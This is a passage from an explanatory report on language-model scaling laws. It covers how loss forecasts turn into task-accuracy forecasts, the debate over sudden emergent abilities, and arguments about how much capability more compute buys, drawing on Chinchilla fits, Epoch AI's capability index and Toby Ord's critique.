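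Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether power-law scaling of the loss requires power laws in the data. They generated a random network of 8,192 points in which every pair had the same chance of a link, and took random walks along the links. They trained two-layer transformers to predict the next point on each walk. The data contained no power laws, yet the loss followed one closely as the models and the amount of data grew. The power-law fits had a mean squared error about 7 times lower than the best exponential fits for model size and about 24 times lower for data.

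The team also trained models on increasingly complex imitations of language. The simplest reproduced only how often one token follows another, and others were generated by small transformers trained on real text.

| Training data | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Pairs of successive tokens | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
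| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The exponents fell as the data became more like language, so they seem to depend on what the model has to learn. These results weaken both explanations, because sequences of separate tokens have no obvious smooth space to divide into regions, and the random walks had no long tail of rare patterns. But the experiment shows only that a power law can arise without a power law in the data. The long tail in real text could still determine the exponents for language, and the fits were cleaner when the links in the network had more unequal probabilities.

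Barkeshli and colleagues also question whether the law is as basic as it looks. Small models often fail because training does not find a good solution, even though their parameters could represent one. Perfect training at every size might therefore remove the power law for model size. *Small-Scale Experiments* provides some evidence against this. Its small models showed no scaling law with 4 combinations of training settings per model size, but an accurate one with 256. Better tuning made the law clearer, at least for models of up to 268 million parameters.

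Overfitting could also end the trend, if larger models memorised more of their training text and did worse on new text. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) proves an upper bound on the gap between training loss and loss on new text. At a constant ratio of tokens to parameters, the bound shrinks as models grow, because the loss varies less from token to token and larger models lose less accuracy when their parameters are stored with fewer bits. For a typical model the bound is about 1.8, almost as large as the loss itself, so it is reassuring about the direction of the trend but gives little information about the size of the gap.

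### Laws that allow a bend

None of these theories rules out a change of slope between 10²⁶ and 10²⁹ FLOP. Ethan Caballero and colleagues proposed a formula in 2022, the broken neural scaling law, that allows for such changes. With one bend and a floor it is

L(C) = E + b × C^(−p) × (1 + (C / d)^(1/f))^(−q × f)

Well below the compute level d, the expression in brackets is close to 1 and the excess loss falls with exponent p. Well above d, the exponent is p + q, so a negative q means slower progress. The constant f sets how gradual the change is. Multiplying by more such factors adds more bends.

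The formula can describe a bend that the runs have already reached, but it is little help in predicting a later one. If every run lies well below d, almost any values of d and q fit equally well. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) compares the bent formula with a simpler power law for predicting benchmark accuracy at up to 6.7 times the largest budget used in the fit. Both were off by less than three percentage points on average. The simpler law was slightly more accurate overall, but the bent one did better in some cases.

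A more limited kind of curvature did improve predictions for the Chinchilla runs. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* fits 221 runs with up to 4 billion parameters and uses the fits to predict 24 larger ones. A power law missed by 1.34% on average, while a surface whose slope changes steadily with scale missed by 0.79%.

Chinchilla's formula is also less accurate when model size and data are badly out of balance. *Skaling* reports errors of several percent in such cases, and found that adding one exponent linking model size and data made extrapolations 1.5 to 3 times more accurate. *Predictable Scale* (2025) reports better extrapolation with Farseer, a refined formula for the loss. The projection to 10²⁹ FLOP keeps model size and data in balance, but a forecast for a heavily overtrained model, or one short of text, does not.

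Even a substantial bend in the scaling curve would be hard to see in the total loss. Suppose the revised constants hold up to 10²⁷ FLOP and the exponent of the excess loss then halves. By 10²⁹ FLOP, excess loss would have fallen by 56% instead of 71%, but total loss would be only 0.009 higher than forecast.

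## Predicting task performance, and whether abilities appear suddenly

Even with a perfect forecast of a model's loss, researchers would not know how many exam questions the model will answer correctly or whether its programs will run. They can often predict a larger model's score on tasks that smaller models already partly solve, sometimes to within two percentage points. Performance is much harder to forecast on tasks that every existing model fails. On some such tasks, models have gone from failure to success after a modest increase in scale, and researchers disagree about how much of that suddenness comes from the models and how much from the scoring.

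### From loss on the answers to accuracy

Predicting a model's accuracy on a task in one step from its size and training data can produce large errors. When Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, their predictions were off by more than 30 percentage points on average. Their average error fell to about 4 points when they first predicted the loss on a task's correct answers and then converted that loss into accuracy.

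The team wanted to forecast the scores of two versions of OLMo 2, an open language model. One had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 4 trillion tokens, and the other had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 5 trillion. To make the forecasts, the team trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, in four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. The whole ladder used less than 1% of the compute used for the two target models. The larger target took about 200 times as much compute as the largest ladder run.

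The forecast for each task has three steps:

1. Measure each ladder model's loss on the text of the correct answers alone, per byte. This is the task loss.
2. Fit Chinchilla's formula to these task losses, with separate constants for each task, and use it to predict the task loss of the large model.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve from task loss to accuracy, and read off the accuracy at the predicted loss.

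The curve in the last step has the form

accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k × (L − L₀)))

where L is the task loss, b is roughly the score from guessing, a is the range between guessing and the best possible score, L₀ is the midpoint and k sets the steepness. The team fitted it to about 1,400 pairs of loss and accuracy from different points in the ladder models' training.

Suppose a test has four answer choices, and b is 25%, a is 75%, L₀ is 0.8 and k is 10. A task loss of 1.2 then gives an accuracy of 26%, a loss of 1.0 gives 34%, 0.8 gives 62.5% and 0.6 gives 91%. The first cut of 0.2 in the loss adds 8 points, and each of the next two adds 29. A forecaster whose models all have losses above 1.2 would see scores between 25% and 26%, which are indistinguishable from guessing on a test of 1,000 questions. The forecaster could not tell from these scores alone where the curve turns upward, even though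 the loss was falling all along.

The table gives the errors for the 7-billion-parameter model, as a percentage of the true value.

| Task | Predicted task loss | Accuracy from the true task loss | Accuracy from both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 2.0% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| HellaSwag (sensible continuations) | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
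| Social IQa (social situations) | 4.3% | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 11.7% | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 13.3% | 4.5% | 9.4% |
| OpenBookQA (basic science facts) | 1.3% | 8.2% | 10.6% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% |

The errors in the two steps can cancel, as for PIQA, or add up, as for ARC-Challenge. On MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa, the forecasts for both targets were within 2 percentage points. The same ladder gave larger errors for a larger target with 32 billion parameters, but the noisier tasks were again harder to predict.

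A developer can identify noisy tasks before training the large model. Bhagia and colleagues measured how much the task loss of their largest ladder model fluctuated over its last ten saved versions. Across ten tasks, this fluctuation correlated at 0.82 with the later error in predicted accuracy. Some of the noise comes from small tests, such as OpenBookQA, which has only 500 questions.

Results also depend on the format of the questions. The team scored each possible answer separately and counted the one with the lowest loss as the model's choice. In the more familiar format, the prompt lists all the options and the model has to reply with a letter. Bhagia and colleagues note that models cannot do this until they have several billion parameters, more than any model on the ladder. A forecaster testing the same small models on the same questions would see steady progress in the first format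 and random guessing in the second.

One-step prediction from compute can also work over shorter extrapolations, as it did over a roughly sevenfold range in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes one-step prediction as reliable when the training conditions are controlled. The two-step method has worked over much longer extrapolations.

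### Prediction across model families

A ladder is useful only to someone who can train one on the same text and with the same design as the target model. Outsiders have to use models that others have released. Owen, for example, fitted curves from training compute to benchmark scores across public models from several developers. But developers get very different results from the same compute, so a single curve for all of them is imprecise.

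Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, got around this by using benchmark scores in place of compute. They collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. They then used principal component analysis to look for a few underlying scores that would reproduce all the others. Three accounted for about 97% of the variation between models. The first, a kind of general ability, accounted for nearly 80% alone. The second emphasised mathematics and code, and the third mainly programming.

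Within most families, each underlying score S rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

S ≈ θ × log C + ν

The constants θ and ν describe how efficiently a model family turns compute into ability, and they differ between families. The relationship between the underlying scores and success on a new task is the same for every family, and again follows an S-shaped curve. One fit can therefore include dozens of models from different developers, whereas a single family usually provides three to five.

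To test the method, the team fitted it to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B and predicted the performance of the other 30. The predictions were accurate for unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, two abilities that other researchers had described as appearing suddenly. Their squared error was much smaller than that of predictions based on compute. Results were similar for three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication, with an even lower compute cutoff for the fitted models. The team published its fitted curves in May 2024, and they remained accurate for models released over the next four months, including Llama 3.1 405B.

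The method also worked for agents, models that take a series of actions to complete a task. Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted GPT-4's scores on two sets of agent tasks using only results from weaker models. Programming ability contributed most to the prediction.

These results are forecasts only in a limited sense. The GPT-4 prediction used GPT-4's own scores on simpler tests, so it required training the model first. For a model that does not exist yet, a forecaster also needs θ and ν for its family, and a new design or a different mix of training text can change both. The method is better at showing that abilities improve together than at predicting when each will appear.

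*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed curve with a neural network, trained on the records of many open models to predict how accuracy will develop. The network's average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves. Part of the gain comes from using the loss on each token, which an average would hide. But the network extends an existing record of accuracy, so it is most useful to a developer partway through a series of models.

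### How often the trend is irregular

Published successes can make task performance look more predictable than it is, because researchers tend to choose tasks with clear trends. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined all but one of the tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. After they suitably transformed the loss, accuracy followed a straight line on 18 of the 46 tasks (39%).

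The other 28 tasks, which included well-known tests, were irregular. On some, accuracy fell as the loss improved, or rose and then fell. Others were too noisy to show a clear line or had no trend. On another group, accuracy stayed flat and then improved quickly, a pattern the team calls breakthrough scaling.

Changing the text used to measure loss can even reverse a comparison between models. Gadre's team trained some models on web pages from C4 and others on RedPajama, a more varied collection. At the same loss on C4, the RedPajama models scored higher on CoQA, a test of conversational question answering. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on computer code instead, the C4 models scored higher. A curve that predicts accuracy from loss is therefore valid only for the text used to measure the loss.

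Small changes in the test can also affect whether accuracy follows a trend. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared both in Gadre's study and in one by Magnusson and colleagues. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA went up and down in Gadre's study but followed a clean trend in Magnusson's. The two versions differed in details such as the number of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in Magnusson's study, but only because the models tested covered too narrow a range of losses.

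Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that the 39% figure describes one set of fairly small models under one set of tests, and that better measurement could raise it. The figure still shows that a forecaster has to establish a trend for each task before relying on it. Gadre's study avoided this problem by predicting the average error over 17 tasks, which followed the loss closely even though many individual tasks did not.

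### The evidence for sudden abilities

Breakthrough scaling attracted wide attention in 2022. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a plot of accuracy against compute, such an ability stays near the level of guessing and then rises well above it. They listed dozens of examples, including these:

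| Ability | Model family | Compute at which it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Adding eight-digit numbers with written intermediate steps | LaMDA | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10²² FLOP |
| Benefiting from written reasoning on maths problems | LaMDA | 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Answering questions that invite common falsehoods | Gopher | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP |
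| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The last example, a test called Word in Context, shows that a failure can be misleading. GPT-3 did no better than guessing at any size. Brown and colleagues suspected that this was because GPT-3 reads text in only one direction, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both. Chinchilla also failed. Then the largest PaLM model, which also reads in one direction, did clearly better than chance after training with about eight times GPT-3's compute.

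An ability can appear with less compute than the table lists. The 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM was smaller and used less compute than GPT-3 and the 137-billion-parameter version of LaMDA, yet it did better than chance on 14 tasks where they did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training text may be one reason. A forecaster who treats an old threshold as permanent will therefore predict that some abilities will appear later than they do.

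The evidence also has gaps because most model families contained only a handful of sizes. PaLM's largest version used about eight times as much compute as the next largest, and a steep but continuous rise between them would look the same as a jump. Ruan and colleagues used a larger collection of models and found continuous S-shaped curves for the four tasks from this list that they examined most closely.

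### How scoring can create a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the choice of score. Their argument starts from a steady fall in the loss. If the loss on a token is L, the model gives the correct token a probability of

p = e^(−L)

which rises steadily as models grow. But many tests give credit only if the whole answer is right. For an answer of n tokens, and if errors are independent of each other, the chance of that is

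p × p × ... × p = pⁿ

With ten tokens, the effect is large:

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

Suppose a test marks a ten-token answer correct only if every token is correct, and a model has the same independent chance of getting each token right. Raising that chance from 0.50 to 0.70 removes an average of two errors per answer, as does raising it from 0.70 to 0.90, but the first improvement raises the test score by about 3 percentage points and the second by about 32. At 0.50, the model's true success rate is about 0.1%, so it would score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten, and early progress would usually not show in the score.

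Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether abilities appear suddenly by giving GPT-3 models two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems. Accuracy on whole answers seemed to jump as the models got larger. When they instead counted how many tokens they had to change to correct each answer, the same outputs showed steady improvement with size. They also wrote many more test questions and found that even the small models did better than chance.

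They then turned to BIG-bench, the large collection of tasks from which many of Wei's examples came. More than 92% of the emergent abilities Wei had identified there appeared under just two scores. One gives credit only for an exact match with the correct answer, and the other gives full credit if the correct option has the highest probability and none otherwise. This percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-bench tasks use those scores. In a more direct test, the team took tasks where LaMDA's performance had jumped and replaced the all-or-nothing score with the Brier score, which measures how far the probabilities are from the correct answer, and the jumps disappeared.

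Finally, the researchers deliberately produced apparent jumps in ability. Small networks that compress and rebuild images improved steadily with size, but they seemed to acquire the ability to do this suddenly when the researchers counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff.

Schaeffer and colleagues' argument separates sharpness from unpredictability, two properties that the word "emergent" combines. A score can rise sharply and still be predictable if a forecaster measures an underlying quantity that changes steadily and calculates the score from it. OpenAI used a similar transformation of the pass rate to forecast GPT-4's coding results. Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that every emergent ability is an illusion, and they acknowledge that errors on different tokens are not independent.

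This approach becomes less reliable for long answers, because a small error in p causes a large error in the predicted success rate. For an answer of 100 tokens, an accuracy of 0.99 per token gives a success rate of 37%, and an accuracy of 0.98 gives 13%, so an error of one percentage point in p changes the prediction by almost a factor of three.

### Jumps that smoother scoring does not remove

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They had found that on six BIG-bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers improved in small models while the test scores stayed flat. But they noted that jumps also occur on tasks where the model only has to choose a category, so errors can't multiply over a long answer. They also couldn't use the improving loss to predict when the scores would rise.

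In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) looked for jumps in performance as loss fell, rather than as model size grew. They trained more than 30 models of 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 tasks. When they plotted performance against loss, the results of different models fell on nearly the same curve. A small model trained for a long time did about as well as a large one trained briefly if both had the same loss.

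On eight of the tasks, accuracy rose from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, it stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached about 2.2 and then began to climb. These four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The team suggests these tasks are simply harder.

To answer Schaeffer's objection, Du and colleagues scored the two exam tests again with the probability of the correct option and with the Brier score. The probability stayed flat above the threshold. The Brier score did improve there, but the improvement did not reflect any knowledge of the answers. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 has a Brier score of

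(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

and a model that confidently picks options at random does worse. Small models were moving towards 0.75 by becoming less overconfident, and they got below it only after the loss passed 2.2. A smooth score can therefore show progress where there is none, just as an all-or-nothing score can hide it.

The evidence for a threshold is still incomplete. Du and colleagues applied the smoother scores only to the two exams, so all-or-nothing scoring could still explain the jump in the maths problems. The evidence from MMLU, one of the two, is also mixed, since Bhagia's team predicted performance on it accurately from models of at most 1.3 billion parameters by scoring the text of each answer. Part of what appears at the threshold may be skill at choosing among listed options rather than the knowledge the exam is meant to test.

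A threshold in the loss would help forecasters in principle, because they can predict loss from compute. However, the value of 2.2 depends on the tokenizer and the text, so nobody can put it into Chinchilla's formula to predict when models will reach it. Researchers also find a threshold only after a model has crossed it. Du and colleagues give no method for locating the next one, and they caution that there may be no further thresholds at larger scales.

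The suddenness may also have a cause inside the network. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) follows models through training and links each new ability to an attention pattern, which determines which earlier tokens the model uses at each position in the text. Abilities appeared abruptly, at times that varied with the random starting parameters. When the researchers copied the learned patterns into an earlier version of a model, the ability appeared there too. Larger models learned the patterns sooner and in more of the runs. If this holds for larger models, scale changes the probability that a model has an ability by the end of training, and a single run at each size can mislead.

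Schaeffer's argument also faces a practical objection, because people usually need the whole task done. A program with one wrong line may not run, and an almost correct sum is still wrong. The move from 3% to 35% therefore changes what the model is useful for, even if gradual improvement in its token predictions explains it completely. A smoother score helps forecasters anticipate the change but does not make it less abrupt for users.

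### How many jumps can add up to a smooth loss

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose an explanation for how the loss could fall smoothly even if individual abilities appear abruptly. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) summarizes the model's assumptions: networks learn separate skills, which Michaud's team calls quanta; they learn the most useful skills first; and how often text requires a skill falls as a power law of the skill's rank.

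The loss from rare skills that a model has not yet learned follows a power law, as in the theory based on a long tail of patterns in text. If learning the skill at rank r lowers the loss in proportion to r^(−1.35), the excess loss after the first n skills are learned falls as n^(−0.35). This exponent matches the size exponent in the corrected Chinchilla fit if the number of skills learned grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

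Each skill makes very little difference to this total. The thousandth skill removes only 0.35 / 1,000, or 0.035%, of the excess loss that remains at that point, which is too small a step to notice in a loss curve. Yet a model that learns this skill could go from failing to succeeding at a task that depends on it. If a task needs several skills, the model can succeed only after it has learned the rarest of them.

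Michaud and colleagues confirmed the prediction on artificial data built from separate skills. For real language models, they grouped tokens by how each would change the parameters in training, and treated each group as a skill. The frequencies of these groups roughly followed a power law with about the right exponent, a result they call tentative. Later work supports the general picture that the average loss hides sudden jumps. According to *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026), researchers have found such jumps by measuring the loss separately for groups of similar examples.

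The order in which models learn skills is less certain. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the model predicts the exponent for parameters well but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. It proposes an alternative in which skills are learned one after another, which gives equal exponents for both. Barkeshli's random walks are another reason for caution because they produced a power law without a long tail of rare patterns.

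Even if the theory is right, forecasters cannot yet use it to predict performance on particular tasks. They would need to know which skills a task requires and where the rarest of them stands in the ranking. No one has listed and ranked the skills needed to write a working program or prove a theorem.

### What a forecaster can predict in advance

Average scores over many tasks are the safest thing to predict, because jumps on different tasks come at different scales and largely even out, as does the noise in individual tests. This is why Gadre's average over 17 tasks was predictable, and why Ruan's general score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. Such predictions apply to models of the same family and to tests hard enough to leave room for improvement.

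Forecasts for a single task can also be good if smaller models already do somewhat better than chance on it. The developer should keep the text, format and scoring the same, and check that the task has a regular trend. Bhagia's results suggest that such a forecast can reach about 200 times the compute of the largest small run, with errors of a few points on large, low-noise tests. A thousandfold projection from today's largest models goes beyond that range.

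When all models score zero on a task, the first step is to check whether they are improving in ways the score doesn't show. Testing more questions, giving partial credit or measuring the loss on the correct answer may reveal such improvement, and forecasters can then treat the task as one that models partly solve. Progress on simpler parts of the task can also be an early sign of the full ability, since models tend to learn the parts before the whole.

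Fine-tuning can also give early warning of new abilities. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) gave small models extra training on a task and found that the ability appeared at a smaller scale than usual. By varying the amount of extra training, they could estimate the scale at which models would acquire the ability without it. In some cases they correctly predicted whether models with up to four times the compute would have the ability. At the recent growth rate of compute, that gives about one year's notice, while a thousandfold projection covers five years.

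*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) is more optimistic and argues for forecasts of individual training runs, with stated margins of error. But predicting when an ability will appear during a run that has already started is easier than predicting the year in which some future model will first solve a task. There is still no tested method for that longer forecast. A lack of visible progress is weak evidence in either direction, as results on the Word in Context benchmark showed.

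## Arguing from more compute to large gains in ability

The best-known arguments for large gains predict ability directly from compute, without using the loss. One compares model generations. Each GPT model used far more compute than the last and could do far more, so multiplying compute by a similar factor again should bring a similar gain. Another extrapolates from the trend in benchmark scores. Both have been fairly accurate so far, although compute was not the only thing that changed between the models they rely on.

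### Counting model generations

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, extrapolates from earlier generations of GPT models in *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), part of the essay series *Situational Awareness*. He compares GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. Counting both growth in compute and gains from better algorithms, he expects about 100,000 times GPT-4's effective compute by the end of 2027, with a range from 1,000 to a million times. His central estimate is roughly the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4, so he expects another jump in ability of the same size, which could produce models able to do an AI researcher's job.

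How much a thousandfold increase in compute should bring on this argument depends on the step chosen for comparison.

| Step | Increase | Steps in a factor of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, training compute | About 10-fold | 3 |
| GPT-2 to GPT-3, training compute | About 75-fold | 1.6 |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4, training compute | About 67-fold | 1.6 |
| GPT-2 to GPT-4, training compute | About 5,000-fold | 0.8 |
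| GPT-2 to GPT-4, effective compute | 30,000-fold to a million-fold | 0.5 to 0.7 |

The figures are based on training compute of 4 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. A thousandfold increase in training compute alone falls a little short of the whole distance from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If algorithms also improved 180-fold over the same five years, the central estimate from Ho and colleagues, effective compute would rise 180,000-fold and match that distance.

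School ages are a poor measure of gains in ability because nobody can say whether the step from pupil to student is the same size as the one before it. A better measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates by combining scores from many benchmarks, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The table uses scores from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

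| Step | Increase in training compute | ECI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | About 10-fold | 118.6 to 125.8 | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 | About 10-fold | 129.8 to 137.2 | 7.4 |
| Grok 2 to Grok 3 | 10- to 15-fold | 130.4 to 138.7 | 8.4 |
| Gopher to Chinchilla | None | 104.0 to 111.0 | 6.9 |

The first three rows support the premise that equal multiples of compute bring equal gains. At 7 to 8 points for each tenfold increase, a factor of 1,000 would add 22 to 25 points, about the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The rows agree so closely partly by luck, because the scores are very uncertain. GPT-4's could be anywhere from 115 to 133.

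Large gains in ability can have causes other than more compute. The last row shows that Chinchilla improved on Gopher almost as much as GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5, though it used no more compute than Gopher.

### What else changed between generations

GPT-3 was mostly a larger GPT-2, but GPT-4 differed from GPT-3 in much more than size. Aschenbrenner roughly estimates from prices that better algorithms account for about half of the growth in effective compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4. He also describes results from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, on tasks that require a series of actions. With the same pretraining compute, GPT-4's base model completed 5% of the tasks, the version OpenAI released completed 20%, and later versions with better post-training, tools and surrounding software completed nearly 40%.

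Comparing models from one company removes some of these differences. In early 2025, Epoch AI's *AI progress is about to speed up* compared Grok 2 with Grok 3 for this reason. Grok 3 used about ten times the compute of other companies' best models and was only somewhat better than them. But it was far better than Grok 2. Epoch AI concluded that xAI's methods were less efficient than its rivals' and that more compute did improve models. This comparison probably still overstates the effect of compute, since xAI was also catching up on methods.

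By a rough calculation, the other causes account for most of the rise in the best ECI score since GPT-4. Globaia, which charts Epoch AI's scores, puts the best ECI at 122 in March 2023 and 174 in November 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. If the flagship models of 2026 used 65 times GPT-4's compute, as the LessWrong estimate has it, then at 8 points per tenfold increase, the added compute accounts for about 14 of those 52 points. The rest did not come from larger pretraining runs, though some of it took compute for experiments and reinforcement learning.

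A forecaster who credits the whole gain between model generations to training compute will expect too much from compute alone, while one who projects compute but assumes that methods stand still will probably expect too little progress overall. Aschenbrenner avoids both mistakes by projecting compute and methods separately, though he has to assume that algorithms and post-training will keep improving at their past rate.

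His compute forecast is on track so far. He thought compute was very likely to reach 100 times GPT-4's by the end of 2027, and that 1,000 times was plausible. Another year of fourfold growth would take it from 65 times GPT-4's compute to 260 times.

### Extending benchmark trends

The second argument extrapolates from past gains without a theory of what caused them. For *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, Epoch AI fitted curves to leading models' scores over time on tests of programming, mathematics and biology, then extended the curves to 2030. It expected that by then AI would write complex scientific software from a plain description, answer hard questions about laboratory procedures, and help mathematicians turn proof sketches into formal proofs. Models had already passed the last of these stages by late 2026.

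These forecasts assume that compute keeps growing, with training runs reaching about 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030. Besides limits on power, chips, data and money, Epoch AI considers two other common reasons to doubt this. The first is that companies might turn to better algorithms instead of larger runs. However, algorithms have been improving throughout the period of rapid scaling, and more efficient methods make extra compute more attractive. The second is that companies might use their chips to run models instead of training them. Epoch AI replies that training and running models currently receive similar amounts of compute, and that the two should grow together because better models have more valuable uses.

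A trend in ability over time can fail even if the relation between compute and ability holds. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute brings the same gain in ability. If compute then grows 2.2-fold a year instead of fourfold, the yearly gain from compute falls by 43%. A curve fitted to scores from the years of faster growth would predict too much improvement, and nobody could foresee the error from benchmark scores alone. Plotting scores against compute avoids this problem, but companies no longer publish the compute figures.

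Extrapolating from trends has worked well over short periods. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best ECI score had risen by about 15.5 points a year since April 2024. In its later list of record scores, the record at the start of 2026 was 155.1. The trend implies a score of 162.7 for 9 June 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5. It implies about 170 for November, somewhat below Fable 5.2's 174. However, Epoch AI refits the index as it adds models, so scores can shift by a few points.

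The same forecast made in April 2024 would have been much less accurate. The best score had been rising by only 8.3 points a year, a rate that would have put it at about 145 in June 2026. The timing of the later acceleration fits the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through problems in writing. Growth in pretraining compute does not explain the acceleration, since almost every leading model until early 2025 used about as much as GPT-4 or less.

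The acceleration may also be narrower than it looks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, compares the ECI to IQ. The size of a point depends on the statistical model behind the index, so a rise from 115 to 130 may not be the same improvement as a rise from 85 to 100. Developers also work towards the benchmarks, and the post suggests that a shared fault in measurement could make two indices accelerate together. These problems are a good reason to distrust small differences in pace, but they are less likely to explain the whole rise since GPT-4, which appears on tests of very different kinds.

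Individual benchmarks also can't measure improvement beyond their maximum score. RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research problems, has a theoretical maximum of about 1.82, yet some respondents to a 2025 forecasting survey predicted higher scores.

### What each equal gain costs

Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies risks to humanity's future, accepts that scaling has produced impressive models, but in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) he objects to how much compute the gains require. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times as much compute as the model before, and in most fields people would expect a visible improvement from 70 times the resources. Under the 2020 law, if accuracy means one divided by the loss, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists rarely call a problem tractable when the compute it requires grows that fast.

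Ord adds that better algorithms do not help with this, since they reduce the compute needed for each step by a constant factor without changing the shape of the curve. That is mostly right for improvements within one design, but less so for the switch from LSTMs to transformers, which Gundlach's team found helps large models far more than small ones.

His most quoted figure needs more care. In the interview *Toby Ord on graphs AI companies would prefer you didn't (fully) understand*, he describes a millionfold increase in compute as the price of halving the error that remains. The figure comes from the 2020 law, which has no floor, so it refers to halving the total loss, including the part that no model could remove. For the excess loss, the exponents from the two Chinchilla fits, 0.155 and 0.178, give

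2^(1/0.155) ≈ 87 and 2^(1/0.178) ≈ 49.

Halving the removable error therefore takes 50 to 90 times the compute, about the increase from one GPT generation to the next. That is a large increase, though far smaller than a factor of a million, and halving the removable error again takes another factor of 50 to 90.

Neither figure shows how much ability the fall in loss will bring. The step from Gopher to Chinchilla lowered the predicted loss by 0.057 and raised the MMLU score by 7.6 points. With the same constants, going from 10²⁶ to 10²⁹ FLOP lowers the predicted loss by 0.066. This thousandfold increase in compute would bring about one Chinchilla-sized improvement if ability follows the absolute fall in loss, or about five if it follows the percentage fall in excess loss. The steady ECI gains per tenfold increase support the percentage reading, because the absolute falls in loss were shrinking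 over the same period. But better methods also contributed to those gains, so the evidence is modest.

Ord gives the main reply to his own objection. Companies care about what a model is worth, and its value may rise much faster than its accuracy. A model that can replace a large share of human labour, or speed up AI research, could repay enormous costs. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* adds that there may be thresholds in value. A $100,000 query would be a bargain if it solved an open research problem that a $100 query could not.

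OpenAI has offered its own revenue as evidence, with charts showing compute and revenue both tripling each year. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ord says it is more likely that higher revenue let the company buy more compute than that more compute raised revenue. He doubts that ten times the compute in one of those years would have brought ten times the revenue. His explanation is plausible, though the charts can't confirm or rule it out. They do show that customers have so far been willing to pay for the growth, which one would not expect from the diminishing-returns objection alone.

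In the same thread, Ord forecast a slight slowdown in 2026 and an appreciable one from 2027. The ECI shows no slowdown in 2026. Ord had allowed for this, since scores on benchmarks that ignore cost can keep rising as companies spend more on each answer. The main part of his forecast, the slowdown from 2027, has yet to be tested.

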